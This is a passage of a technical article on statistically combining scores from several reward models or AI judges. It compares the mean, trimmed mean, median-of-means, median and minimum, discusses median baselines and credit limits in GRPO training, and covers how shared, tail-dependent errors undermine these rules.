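The trimmed mean has a guarantee of the same kind. Oliveira and colleagues proved in January 2025 that if the variance is finite and you drop x²/2 readings (rounded up) from each end, the error exceeds (12.2 + 9.7x) · σ/√N with probability at most 4e^(−x²/2). For a failure probability of 0.001, x is 4.07, so you drop nine readings from each end and the error bound is about 52σ/√N. This is worse than the mean's bound of 31.6σ/√N, but for a failure probability of one in a million, the trimmed mean's bound is 65σ/√N and the mean's is 1,000σ/√N.

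A much sharper theorem in the same paper reduces the factor to 1 + x, or 5.1, if some moment of order above 2 is finite. Under that assumption, the same amount of trimming also works for a range of failure probabilities. But with δ = 0.001, the theorem requires at least about a billion readings. It explains why light trimming works so well in very large samples, but it gives no guarantee for 100 readings of a judge.

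The theorem on infinite variance and corrupted data, which the preceding section used to choose how much to trim, gives an error bound with two parts. One part shrinks as readings accumulate, at the same rate as for median-of-means. The other depends only on the corrupted share ε and the spread of the uncorrupted readings, and is proportional to σ√ε when the variance is finite. If 5 per cent of readings are corrupted, collecting 100 times as many at the same corruption rate leaves this second part unchanged.

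A third estimator, from the mathematician Olivier Catoni, reduces the influence of extreme readings without dropping any. The mean is the value y at which the differences X_i − y sum to zero. Catoni's estimate is the value at which they sum to zero after each is multiplied by a scale factor and passed through a function that grows slowly, such as ln(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x and its mirror image for negative x. A scaled difference of 100 then counts as only 8.5. Lugosi and Mendelson report that this achieves the best possible constant, but the right scale factor depends on the variance σ², which is rarely known. An upper bound on σ² can replace it, but the guarantee is then looser.

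The table compares the guarantees for large N and any distribution with finite variance.

| Rule | Guaranteed error as a multiple of σ/√N, for δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, 9 readings dropped at each end | 52 |
| Mean | 31.6 |
| Median-of-means, 56 blocks | 15 |
| Median-of-means, 33 blocks | 11.5 |
| Catoni's estimator, σ² known | 3.9 |
| Lower limit for any rule | 2.6 |

These factors are proven for the worst distribution and don't describe how the rules usually perform. For normally distributed readings, the mean's actual factor is 3.3.

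Median-of-means, the trimmed mean and Catoni's estimator all require choosing the failure probability δ in advance. Lugosi and Mendelson show that if we know only that the variance is finite, no single estimate can have a guarantee of this quality at two very different values of δ. But if the third moment is also finite, median-of-means with a number of blocks proportional to √N works for a wide range of δ at once.

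### How to form the blocks

Block size matters most when some readings are simply wrong, for instance because the judge occasionally fails to parse an answer. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for this case. If each reading is corrupt with probability κ, a block of m readings is clean with probability (1 − κ)^m. Most blocks will be clean only if this exceeds one half, so m should be below about 0.69/κ. With 5 per cent corruption, that allows at most 13 readings per block. But very small blocks have noisy averages and bring median-of-means closer to the plain median. When δ is not specified, a common default is ln N blocks, or about five for 100 readings.

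An adversary who knows the blocks can move the median-of-means arbitrarily far by placing one huge reading in each of at least half of the blocks. With 100 readings in five blocks, this takes only three bad readings, whereas the plain median stays bounded with up to 49 bad readings.

A later paper by the same group, *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026), simulated accidental corruption by adding 8 to each of 16 readings out of 128. The readings were divided into eight blocks of 16. With two bad readings in each block, every block average rose by 1, and median-of-means did no better than the mean, with a typical error of about 1.0. The rule of thumb predicts this, because it limits blocks to five readings at 12.5 per cent corruption. When all 16 bad readings were in one block, the typical error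 of median-of-means fell to 0.12. Readings that are likely to fail together, such as those from one faulty session, therefore belong in the same block.

In the simulations, the variance of median-of-means was 36 per cent higher than the mean's with clean normal readings, and still 11 per cent higher with readings from a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom (tail index 3). Median-of-means reduces the chance of a very large error but can slightly increase the average squared error.

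### One reading per proxy, and errors that repeat

None of these guarantees helps with five proxies that each score a candidate once. With one reading per block, median-of-means is just the median of the five scores, whose behavior follows from the tail indices in the preceding section. The general bound requires a finite σ, which the running example lacks. Even with a finite σ, the bound would guarantee only that the probability of an error above 2σ is at most e^(−5/8), or 54 per cent.

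Each reading of a proxy is V + X + noise, where X is the proxy's error on that candidate and the noise changes from one reading to the next. More readings reduce the effect of the noise but not X, so any good estimate of the proxy's average approaches V + X rather than V. If X follows the running example's distribution, the largest error among 1,000 candidates is about 100 whether a single proxy reads each candidate once or a million times. Asking more people is better than asking one person repeatedly, because each new rater has a different X, but any mistake that all raters make remains.

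El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, analyze systematic error in right-or-wrong rewards. A checker accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₊ and rejects a right one with probability ρ₋. If a share p of a model's answers is right, the average reward is

ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) · p.

With ρ₊ = 0.2, ρ₋ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the average is 0.55, and scoring more answers only makes the estimate of 0.55 more precise. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that training on such rewards still improves the model but settles at a lower success rate than training on correct rewards, however long it continues. They estimate the two error rates and correct for them, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. This correction works when the error rates are the same for all answers to a question, but it cannot identify a particular answer that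 the checker misjudges every time.

When readings come from several proxies, it is safer to combine each proxy's readings first and then take the median across proxies than to pool all the readings before blocking. Suppose there are five proxies with 100 readings each for a candidate, and every reading from one proxy is 500 too high. If the readings are pooled, random blocks of 20 would contain about four of that proxy's readings each, so every block average would rise by about 100, and so would their median. If each proxy forms its own block, only one of the five averages is wrong, and it has little effect on the median.

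### A median across outputs

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several outputs for the same prompt and one reward source scores them all. To get each output's advantage, the training program subtracts a baseline, normally the group's mean reward, from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

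Several recent papers replace the mean baseline with a median. This median is taken over one proxy's scores for different outputs, whereas the median in the preceding section was taken over different proxies' scores for one output. Only a median across proxies can correct an overestimate. A median baseline shifts all the rewards by the same amount, so it would not affect best-of-n selection.

Suppose five outputs are equally good and deserve a reward of 1, but the proxy gives them 1, 1, 1, 1 and 21. The mean is 5, so the advantages before dividing by the standard deviation are −4, −4, −4, −4 and 16. Training would discourage four good outputs because of an error on the fifth. Using the median, which is 1, as the baseline gives advantages of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 20. Training then no longer discourages the first four outputs, but it reinforces the overscored one slightly more.

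### Results with median baselines

In *MC-GRPO*, Kim (January 2026) tested a median baseline for training with few outputs per prompt. The method generates one extra output to make the group size odd, then subtracts the median reward from each reward and divides by the median absolute deviation. The median output has an advantage of zero, so the method leaves it out of the update, and the number of outputs that affect training stays the same.

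Kim is concerned that small groups can give advantages the wrong sign. The mean of a group of only two or four outputs can be far from the average over many outputs, so an output that is better than average can get a negative advantage. Kim treated the sign from 128 outputs per prompt as correct and found fewer wrong signs with the median than with the mean. Deliberately flipping signs during training lowered accuracy, which supports the explanation that wrong signs harm training.

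The table shows the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the school mathematics test GSM8K. The middle column is a control that also generates an extra output but keeps the mean baseline.

| Outputs used per prompt | Mean baseline | Mean baseline, one extra output | Median baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9% | 79.7% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 84.5% | 83.3% | 84.6% |

The extra output does not explain the gain. (The paper's main table lists two extra outputs for the run with two outputs, but its control table lists one.) Across five combinations of model and test, the gain with two outputs ranged from 1.4 to 4.6 points, while training took 14 to 23 per cent longer. With eight outputs, the gain was usually small, though it was 2.6 points for one model. The tables give only one accuracy for each setting, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller differences is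 due to chance.

These results are weak evidence about heavy tails, because the rewards came from answer checkers and lay between 0 and 2. Kim acknowledges that learned reward models may behave differently. Dividing by the median absolute deviation is also risky when many rewards are equal. For the rewards 1, 1, 1, 1 and 21, that deviation is zero, and only a small constant in the denominator keeps the advantage for 21 finite. That advantage would be very large unless the training code limits it elsewhere.

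The March 2026 paper by Li and colleagues does test large reward errors. Two language models answer a question, criticize each other's answers and rewrite their own. To compute the baseline, the training program splits the rewards into blocks, computes a robust center of each block instead of its mean, and takes the median of these centers. In the noisy runs, the researchers picked a fifth of the groups and added a spike, drawn from a Cauchy distribution and capped at 10, to the highest reward in each.

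The evidence is encouraging but limited. One model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 32.5 per cent on the competition test AMC23, up from 22.5 per cent with ordinary GRPO, but the test has only 40 problems, so the gain is four problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model gained 0.6 points and a larger one gained nothing. In a separate drone navigation test that changed only the estimator, the success rate in unfamiliar surroundings rose from 3.7 to 6.3 per cent.

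Simulations in the same paper show that robust centers can be less accurate than the mean. With 200 readings from a skewed lognormal distribution, the average error was 2.44 for the new estimator and 0.44 for the mean. With a symmetric power law of index 1.5, the errors were 1.33 and 0.41. The paper nevertheless presents both as cases where the estimator helps. In the lognormal case, a robust center discounts the rare large values that pull up the mean, just as the plain median discounts the readings that reveal the flawed code. The symmetric power law has no values near its mean, only a cluster on each side, and robust centers tend to settle in one of the clusters. The estimator was clearly better when outliers of 100 in either direction replaced 5 per cent of normal readings, with an average error of 0.10 against 1.28 for the mean.

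### Limiting the credit for one output

In September 2026, Li and colleagues proved that a robust baseline alone is not enough. As one reward in a group of G grows without limit, ordinary GRPO gives that output an advantage that approaches √(G − 1). The advantages of all the other outputs approach the same small negative value, so training no longer distinguishes good ones from bad. Replacing the mean with a robust center, while still dividing by the typical distance from it, changes little, because the overscored output's advantage approaches √G and the others approach zero. Dividing by a robust measure of spread preserves the differences among the other outputs, but the overscored output's advantage then grows without limit.

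Their method, RoVR-GSPO, therefore also limits how much any one reward can count. It replaces each reward's distance u from the center with u/√(1 + (u/κ)²), which is close to u for small distances and never exceeds κ. It then divides the result by the typical size. The next table applies the three versions to rewards of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 21, with κ = 1 and the plain median as the robust center.

| Reward | Mean baseline | Median baseline | Median baseline, limited credit |
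|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.62 | −0.11 | −1.12 |
| 1 (two outputs) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.37 | 0.11 | 1.12 |
| 21 | 1.99 | 2.23 | 1.58 |

With the mean baseline, training discourages even the output that scored 2. The median corrects the signs but leaves almost no difference between the ordinary outputs, and limiting the credit restores that difference. The researchers found the same pattern in 5,000 groups of 16 saved rewards after shifting one reward in each group by 16 standard deviations. The ordinary method kept 3.6 per cent of the original contrast between the other outputs, a robust center alone kept 3.5 per cent, and limiting the credit kept 52 per cent.

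RoVR-GSPO had a higher average accuracy than its parent method, GSPO, in all 20 combinations of model, reward source and mathematics test, over three training runs each. The average gains ranged from 1.3 to 4.0 points, and for both models they were larger with a learned reward model than with an answer checker. Only part of the improvement comes from how the method treats rewards, because it also changes how training weighs the probabilities of individual tokens. In the setting with the 4.0-point gain, the reward changes alone added 1.0 point and the token changes alone added 2.2.

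Even with limited credit, the overscored output in the table still has the highest advantage, because one proxy's scores aren't enough to identify the 21 as an error. If four more proxies each give that output a 1, the median across the five is 1, and the output's advantage falls to zero in a group whose median is also 1. With several proxies, the program should therefore take the median across proxies for each output before it computes a baseline across outputs.

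## Deciding when the minimum helps

The minimum is far too high only if every proxy greatly overrates the candidate, but it is far too low if even one proxy greatly underrates it. The median and the trimmed mean treat overestimates and underestimates alike. The minimum can therefore be the best or the worst of the rules, depending on which tail of the errors is heavy and how one uses the score.

### The two tails of the minimum

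Suppose k proxies have independent errors that each exceed t with probability t^(-a). The minimum's error exceeds t only if all k errors do, so

P(minimum error > t) = t^(-ka).

With five proxies and an index of 1.5, the minimum has an upper tail index of 7.5. In the running example, one candidate in 1,000 has a minimum error above 1,000^(1/7.5), or about 2.5, compared with 8 for the median and 58 for the mean. The winner's error would reach 8 only in a pool of about 6 million candidates. If the proxies have different indices, the minimum's index is their sum. If one proxy has a light upper tail, so does the minimum.

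This makes a large difference to selection when true values vary little. If they are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring one in 1,000 candidates have an expected V of about 3.1 with the minimum, by a rough numerical integration. The median gives 0.6, and selecting on the true value gives 3.4. The minimum's advantage, like the median's, fades under stronger selection. For the top one in a million, expected V falls to about 1.4.

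Now reverse the example, so that each proxy underestimates by more than t with probability t^(-1.5). The minimum is too low by more than t if any one proxy is:

P(minimum error < −t) = 1 − (1 − t^(-a))^k ≈ k · t^(-a).

Taking the minimum of k proxies leaves the lower tail index at a but makes a large underestimate about k times as likely. A single proxy underestimates by more than 10 with a probability of 3.2 per cent. The probability is about 15 per cent for the minimum of five proxies, 1.4 per cent for their mean and 0.03 per cent for their median. The mean's lower tail has the same index as the minimum's, but a single error has to be five times as large to pull the mean down as far, so large underestimates are about 11 times rarer with the mean than with the minimum.

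### What a heavy lower tail costs

When the aim is to pick one winner from many similar candidates, the minimum's underestimates do little harm. In the reversed example, the minimum is more than 10 too low for about 150 of 1,000 candidates, but the other 850 include plenty of good ones. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring candidate of 1,000 has an expected V of about 2.8 with the minimum and 3.2 with the median.

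Using the minimum does more harm when a few candidates are much better than the rest. In the reversed example, if one candidate is 5 points better than 999 equally good ones, selecting by the minimum misses it about 28 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent for the median. Even with a 20-point lead, the minimum misses it about 5 per cent of the time. The harm is greater if proxies tend to fail on unusual candidates, because the best candidate is often unusual. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes the same danger in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where too much pessimism gives high-quality policies scores that are too low, and training then excludes them.

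A heavy lower tail does the most harm when the minimum is averaged over many candidates, as in a benchmark. In the reversed example, the minimum is 8.0 points below the true value on average, and the 15 per cent of candidates with shortfalls above 10 points account for more than half of that average shortfall. The largest shortfall among 1,000 candidates is typically about 292 points, which alone lowers the benchmark average by 0.3. One bad reading can easily make two equally good systems differ by that much.

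Large negative errors cause a similar problem in training. If five such proxies score a group of eight outputs, there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one output's minimum will be more than 10 points too low. Suppose the minimum gives five outputs scores of 4, 5, 6, 7 and −80, and the last output should have scored 8. Ordinary GRPO would assign advantages of 0.46, 0.49, 0.51, 0.54 and −2.0, so training would discourage the best output and barely distinguish between the other four.

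The minimum is also noisier than the mean or median when neither tail is heavy. For five normal errors with a variance of 1, its variance is 0.45, compared with 0.29 for the median and 0.2 for the mean. It is biased too, lying on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true value. This bias does not change the ranking if every candidate is equally hard to judge. But if the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for some candidates and 3 for others, the harder candidates' scores fall by an extra 2.3 points on average. A cautious user may want this penalty. The bias also grows with the number of proxies, so a candidate with a missing score has a slight advantage.

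### When both tails are heavy

The minimum is the lowest of the k order statistics, and any of the others can also serve as the combined score. The score at rank j, counting from the lowest, is far too high only if at least k − j + 1 proxies are, and far too low only if at least j are. If each proxy's error has upper tail index a₊ and lower tail index a₋, the combined score's error has upper tail index (k − j + 1)a₊ and lower tail index j · a₋.

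The table assumes five proxies whose errors have the running example's tail in both directions, so each proxy has a 3.2 per cent chance of being more than 10 too high and the same chance of being more than 10 too low.

| Rule | Upper index | Lower index | More than 10 too high | More than 10 too low | Winner's error, 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.000003% | 15% | 2.5 |
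| Second-lowest score | 6 | 3 | 0.0005% | 0.9% | 4 |
| Median | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 8 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 58 |

The second-lowest score is an attractive compromise. It keeps most of the minimum's protection against overestimates, and one malfunctioning proxy cannot make it collapse.

The smaller of the two indices is largest when j is close to (k + 1) · a₊ / (a₊ + a₋). This gives the median when the tails are equal, and the second-lowest of five scores when the upper index is 1.5 and the lower index is 3. When choosing a single winner, it makes sense to use a somewhat lower j than the formula gives, because an overestimate can decide the outcome while an underestimate usually removes only one candidate.

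### Subtracting a penalty for disagreement

Another compromise is to take the mean and subtract λ times the standard deviation of the candidate's scores. The idea is that proxies disagree when one of them is wrong. Suppose four scores are equal and the fifth is higher by d. The mean rises by 0.2d and the standard deviation (dividing by five) by 0.4d, so the combined score falls by 0.2d when λ = 1.

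If m of the k proxies make the same large overestimate, the combined score rises only if m/k exceeds λ²/(1 + λ²). With five proxies and λ = 1, at least three must overestimate, so the upper tail index is 4.5, as for the median. With λ = 2, all five must overestimate, as for the minimum.

The weakness is that the standard deviation is very sensitive to extreme scores. In the running example, no proxy underestimates, yet a single error above 50 lowers the combined score by more than 10. This happens to about 1.4 per cent of candidates. A good candidate can therefore lose because one proxy overestimated it, which cannot happen with the median or the minimum. An underestimate of d lowers the score even more, by 0.6d.

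Coste and colleagues instead subtract λ times the variance from the mean, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization. With λ = 0.5, the value they use for best-of-n, an overestimate of 45 by one of five proxies raises the mean by 9 but adds a penalty of 162. Because the penalty grows with the square of the error, the combined score's lower tail index is half that of a single proxy. In the running example it is 0.75, so the combined score has no finite mean. The right λ also depends on the units, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

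Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. They imagine an adversary who shifts weight towards the lower scores but pays a KL cost for doing so. The resulting score is

−β · ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r runs over the proxies' scores and β sets how expensive the shift is. A very large β gives the mean, and β close to 0 gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

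For other distributions, the variance version is only an approximation, and it can fall below the lowest score. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. With β = 0.25, the exact formula gives −0.60, while the variance version gives −1.48. Five scores are also too few to estimate a variance well. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error at about 71 per cent, assuming normal errors, but still recommend the variance version as a default for small ensembles.

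The exact formula does not solve the problem of heavy lower tails. For five scores, its result is never more than β · ln 5 above the minimum, so a collapsed score lowers it almost as much as it lowers the minimum. For heavy tails, Hahami and colleagues suggest averaging the lowest part of the distribution, which is called conditional value at risk. With five proxies, one could average the two lowest scores. This gives an upper index of 6 in the running example, but one very low score still has half the weight in the average.

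A penalty based on the median absolute deviation is more robust. With five proxies, the median minus a multiple of this deviation becomes extreme only if at least three scores are extreme. But a single low score barely changes the result, which is a drawback when that score is right.

### A lone low score

The main objection to the median is that the one low score it ignores may come from the only proxy that detected a real harm. In the earlier example of the flawed code, the median of five judges nearly always ranks the flawed piece first. The minimum ranks it first only if all five miss the flaw, which happens 33 per cent of the time, and the mean is wrong equally often. With 14 judges who each still have a 20 per cent chance of spotting the flaw, the flawed piece ranks first 4 per cent of the time under the minimum, 20 per cent under the mean and 99 per cent under the median.

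The minimum looks good here because the judges never mark the sound piece down by mistake. If each judge malfunctions on 1 per cent of candidates and returns a very low score, the minimum of 14 judges rejects 13 per cent of sound candidates. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a system that raises an alarm if any detector does. A second detector raised the number of detected shifts from 46 to 48 out of 49, and a third did not increase it further. Each added detector also raises the false-alarm rate unless one makes all of them less sensitive.

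The next table shows how each rule scores a candidate that most proxies rate at 9. The penalty rule uses λ = 1.

| Rule | One low score (9, 9, 9, 9, −1) | Two low scores (9, 9, 9, −1, −1) | One very high score (9, 9, 9, 9, 59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 5 | 19 |
| Median | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | 9 | 5.7 | 9 |
| Second-lowest score | 9 | −1 | 9 |
| Minimum | −1 | −1 | 9 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 3 | 0.1 | −1 |

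No rule can determine from these scores alone whether the low one is correct. The scores 9, 9, 9, 9 and −1 fit two explanations equally well: a true value of 9 with one error of −10, or a true value of −1 with four errors of +10. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that adding any amount to a candidate's quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged. Choosing between the explanations requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

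Knowing how often low scores come from real harms and how often from malfunctions helps in choosing between the minimum and the second-lowest score. Suppose 5 per cent of candidates contain a real harm, each proxy has a 20 per cent chance of detecting it, and each proxy independently malfunctions on 1 per cent of sound candidates. The chance that a candidate is harmful is then 31 per cent if it has exactly one low score and 92 per cent if it has exactly two. If rejecting a sound candidate is about as bad as accepting a harmful one, the second-lowest score is the better choice. If accepting a harmful one is much worse, a 31 per cent chance is reason enough to reject, and the minimum is better. The safety benchmark *AILuminate* (2025), for example, uses an ensemble of evaluators designed to minimize the rate at which it passes a harmful response as safe.

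The easiest way to check whether a low score is informative or a malfunction is to run the proxy again, which will usually clear a random failure but not a systematic one. A missing or unreadable answer should count as missing, not as a low score. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports that AI judges failed on an average of 3.4 per cent of samples in one dataset. If a program recorded such failures as zeros, the minimum score from five independent judges would be zero for about 16 per cent of candidates.

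It also helps to see whether the low-scoring proxy gives a checkable reason. If a judge writes "the function crashes on an empty list", one can test that and ask the high-scoring judges about the defect. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) provides evidence that this can work. A panel of three AI judges checked claims against evidence that partly supported and partly refuted them. The judges could answer "conflicting", but the majority chose one side for 28 of 150 such claims. For example, the panel called the claim that face masks cause hypoxia refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96. The evidence refuted the claim for healthy people but included a qualification about lung patients who wear N95 masks for long periods.

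Xu then asked newer judges, in a fresh context, whether the evidence pointed both ways. Two of them reported a conflict for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly chosen a side, and for fewer than 12 per cent of those on which choosing a side had been correct. If these rates applied to the earlier example, a confirmation from one high-scoring judge would raise the chance of real harm from 31 to about 71 per cent. But a check that detects most conflicts can still overturn many correct verdicts if it is used as a veto. When Xu used a separate checker's findings alone to decide the verdicts, accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78 to 39 per cent.

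The best guide to whether the minimum will help is a record of how often low scores have turned out to be right. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 language models' verdicts on feedback for 366 faulty student programs with human labels. Most of the models accepted over 96 per cent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught only 19.2 per cent. Rejecting feedback when at least four of the 14 models rejected it caught 30.9 per cent and still accepted 95.5 per cent of the valid feedback.

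Rejecting an item when at least four of the 14 judges object amounts to using the fourth-lowest score, which is well below the median but above the minimum. The strictest judge alone rejected 16.2 per cent of the valid feedback, so letting any single judge veto an item would probably reject at least that much. About 7.5 per cent of the feedback was invalid, so in 1,000 items the four-vote rule would catch about 23 invalid ones and wrongly reject about 42 valid ones. Jain and colleagues needed the human labels to choose the threshold, and a different task might need a different one. Their rule was also robust to the 9.7 per cent of verdicts that were missing or malformed, because it counted only actual objections. A rule requiring ten votes for acceptance did worse because every missing verdict counted against the item.

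Another option is to rank the candidates by their median scores, then have a person or a more thorough test examine the winner only if one of its scores is far below the others. In the reversed example, roughly one winner in seven would need this check. The ranking keeps the median's protection against malfunctions, and a single low score is still investigated before anyone uses the result.

### Tests on reward models

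Coste and colleagues carried out the best-known test of the minimum in 2023. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human raters, to label pairs of answers. They then trained five much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, on the same labeled data but with different random seeds. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

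With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, all three rules (mean, minimum and variance penalty) beat the average single reward model. The final score from the large model was up to about 30 per cent higher with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, quality eventually declined under the mean as n grew, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty. This would be expected if single models sometimes make large overestimates, though the experiment didn't measure the tails of the errors.

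In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty only reduced the decline. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered quality considerably. Coste and colleagues acknowledged that the minimum can be too conservative. They did not test the median, and they left larger models and other datasets to later work.

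Later results are less favorable to the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it performed worse overall than the other rules they tried. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) repeated the comparison with ensembles of four reward models. On a test of helpfulness, the mean agreed with human preferences 55.0 per cent of the time, the minimum 54.8 per cent and the variance penalty 54.6 per cent. This test uses ordinary pairs of answers, so it provides little evidence about extreme errors. In reinforcement learning, a single model made by merging several specialized components generally did better than all three ensembles.

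Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) tested pessimism more directly in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but did not include the plain minimum. They trained a small language model without a KL penalty and recorded its highest improvement during training on a separate reward model, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Peak improvement |
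|---|---|
| Guarding against the worst plausible reward | 0.79 |
| Mean of an ensemble | 0.94 |
| Ensemble mean with a disagreement penalty | 1.00 |
| Single reward model, PPO | 1.20 |
| Single reward model, GRPO | 1.27 |
| Guarding against the worst plausible regret | 1.43 |

The most pessimistic method performed worst, and both ensembles performed worse than a single reward model. The best method was also cautious, but about regret, which is the gap between the chosen policy and the best alternative under the same reward.

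Minimizing the largest regret can work better than maximizing the lowest score. Suppose three proxies give candidate A scores of 9, 8 and 3, and candidate B scores of 6, 6 and 4. The minimum selects B, by 4 to 3. But choosing A gives up at most 1 point on any proxy, while choosing B gives up as many as 3, so minimizing regret selects A. The third proxy scores both candidates low, so its low score for A is weak evidence against A. However, minimizing regret doesn't protect against a malfunction that affects only one candidate. If the third proxy gave A −40, choosing A would appear to give up 44 points, and both rules would select B.

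Theoretical work still uses the minimum. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), a paper on training directly on preference pairs, takes the lowest of several reward estimates and cites Coste and colleagues as its model for this.

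## Checking whether the proxies share their extreme errors

The median, the trimmed mean and the minimum beat the mean in the running example because the five proxies make their extreme errors on different candidates. Real proxies often share some of these errors, and even a small amount of sharing removes most of the protection these methods provide.

### A common error passes through every rule

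Split each proxy's error into a part C that is the same for all the proxies and a part E_i of its own:

X_i = C + E_i.

The scores are then V + C + E_i. Adding the same number to all five scores raises their mean, median, trimmed mean and minimum by exactly that number, so each of these rules gives

V + C + (the same rule applied to the E_i).

This result is exact and requires no assumption about the distributions. It also holds for the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, because C does not change how far apart the scores are. A penalty for disagreement therefore cannot detect an error that all the proxies share.

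If C and the E_i are independent and follow power laws, the tail index of the combined error is the smaller of C's tail index and the tail index of the rule applied to the E_i. A heavy-tailed C therefore makes the combined score heavy-tailed under every rule. If C follows the running example's distribution, the winner among 1,000 candidates has an error of at least about 100 under every rule, the same as with a single proxy.

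A rare error shared by all the proxies can be almost unnoticeable in a small pool. Suppose the E_i follow the running example's distribution, and the shared error C is zero for 99 per cent of candidates and follows the same distribution for the rest. The table gives the winner's error to leading order.

| Rule | 1,000 candidates, no common error | 1,000 candidates, rare common error | 1 million candidates, no common error | 1 million candidates, rare common error |
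|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58 | 59 | 5,800 | 5,900 |
| Trimmed mean | 7 | 9 | 72 | 460 |
| Median | 8 | 9 | 36 | 460 |
| Minimum | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 460 |

In the larger pool, about 10,000 candidates have an error that the proxies share, and the largest of these errors determines the result under every rule except the mean.

Capping each score at a fixed limit bounds the effect of C, which helps in reinforcement learning but not much in best-of-n selection. With a cap of 10 and true values near zero, a candidate with a common error of 100 scores 10 on all five proxies and probably still wins.

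The same flaw may also affect the proxies by different amounts. The minimum still helps if at least one proxy does not share the error.

### Tail dependence and ordinary correlation

Most sharing is partial, and statisticians measure it with the tail dependence coefficient. Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, define it for two quantities after replacing each value by its percentile. In the upper tail it is

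λ = limit, as u approaches 1, of P(X₂ is above its u-quantile | X₁ is above its u-quantile).

Roughly, λ is the probability that the second proxy makes one of its most extreme overestimates on a candidate where the first proxy does too. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The lower-tail version is the same probability for underestimates. Because the definition uses percentiles, the proxies don't need a common unit.

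In the example with the rare common error, a single proxy's own extreme errors are about 100 times as common as the shared ones, so two proxies rarely have extreme errors at the same time, and λ is only about 0.01. Yet in the larger pool, this small λ goes with a 13-fold increase in the median's error.

Ordinary correlation can miss tail dependence because it mostly reflects typical errors. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, warned that correlation is a natural measure of dependence for normal and similar distributions but is misleading elsewhere. It is undefined for errors with infinite variance.

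The Student t distribution shows how far the two measures can diverge. For two errors with ν degrees of freedom and correlation ρ, Frahm and colleagues give

λ = 2 · P(T > √((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where T has a Student t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ν = 3 and a correlation of exactly zero, λ is 0.12. By contrast, take two normal errors with a correlation of 0.5. When one is in its top 0.1 per cent, the other is too about 5 per cent of the time, and this share falls to zero at more extreme levels.

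The sample correlation can also depend on a single candidate. Suppose two proxies have independent everyday errors with a variance of 1, and both are 100 too high on one candidate in 1,000. In a sample of 1,000, the correlation is near 0 if no such candidate is included and about 0.91 if one is.

Estimating λ directly is hard too. Frahm and colleagues plotted 2,000 draws from a mixture of two normal distributions, for which λ is 0, beside 2,000 draws from a distribution with a λ of 0.64. The plots looked much the same, and so did the estimates at every threshold they tried. In a separate simulation with 5,000 observations and a true λ of 0, the average estimates from six methods ranged from 0.12 to 0.36. They recommend testing for tail dependence before estimating it and comparing several estimators. They show that fitting a normal distribution to each heavy-tailed variable can hide nearly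 all of the dependence, so there is reason to work with ranks.

The limit matters less for choosing an aggregator than how often the proxies fail together at the error levels that determine which candidate is selected from a pool of the intended size. One can count these joint failures directly.

### A tenth of the failures is enough

Suppose each of five proxies fails on 1 per cent of candidates, where a failure is an overestimate large enough to make a poor candidate win. If the failures are independent, the median fails on about one candidate in 100,000 (10 · 0.01³).

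Now suppose a tenth of each proxy's failures occur in all five at once. These shared failures affect one candidate in 1,000, so every rule in the table fails at least that often.

| Rule | Failures needed | Failure rate if independent | Failure rate if a tenth are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 22 |
| Trimmed mean | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 560 |
| Median | 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
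| Second-lowest score | 4 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Minimum | 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

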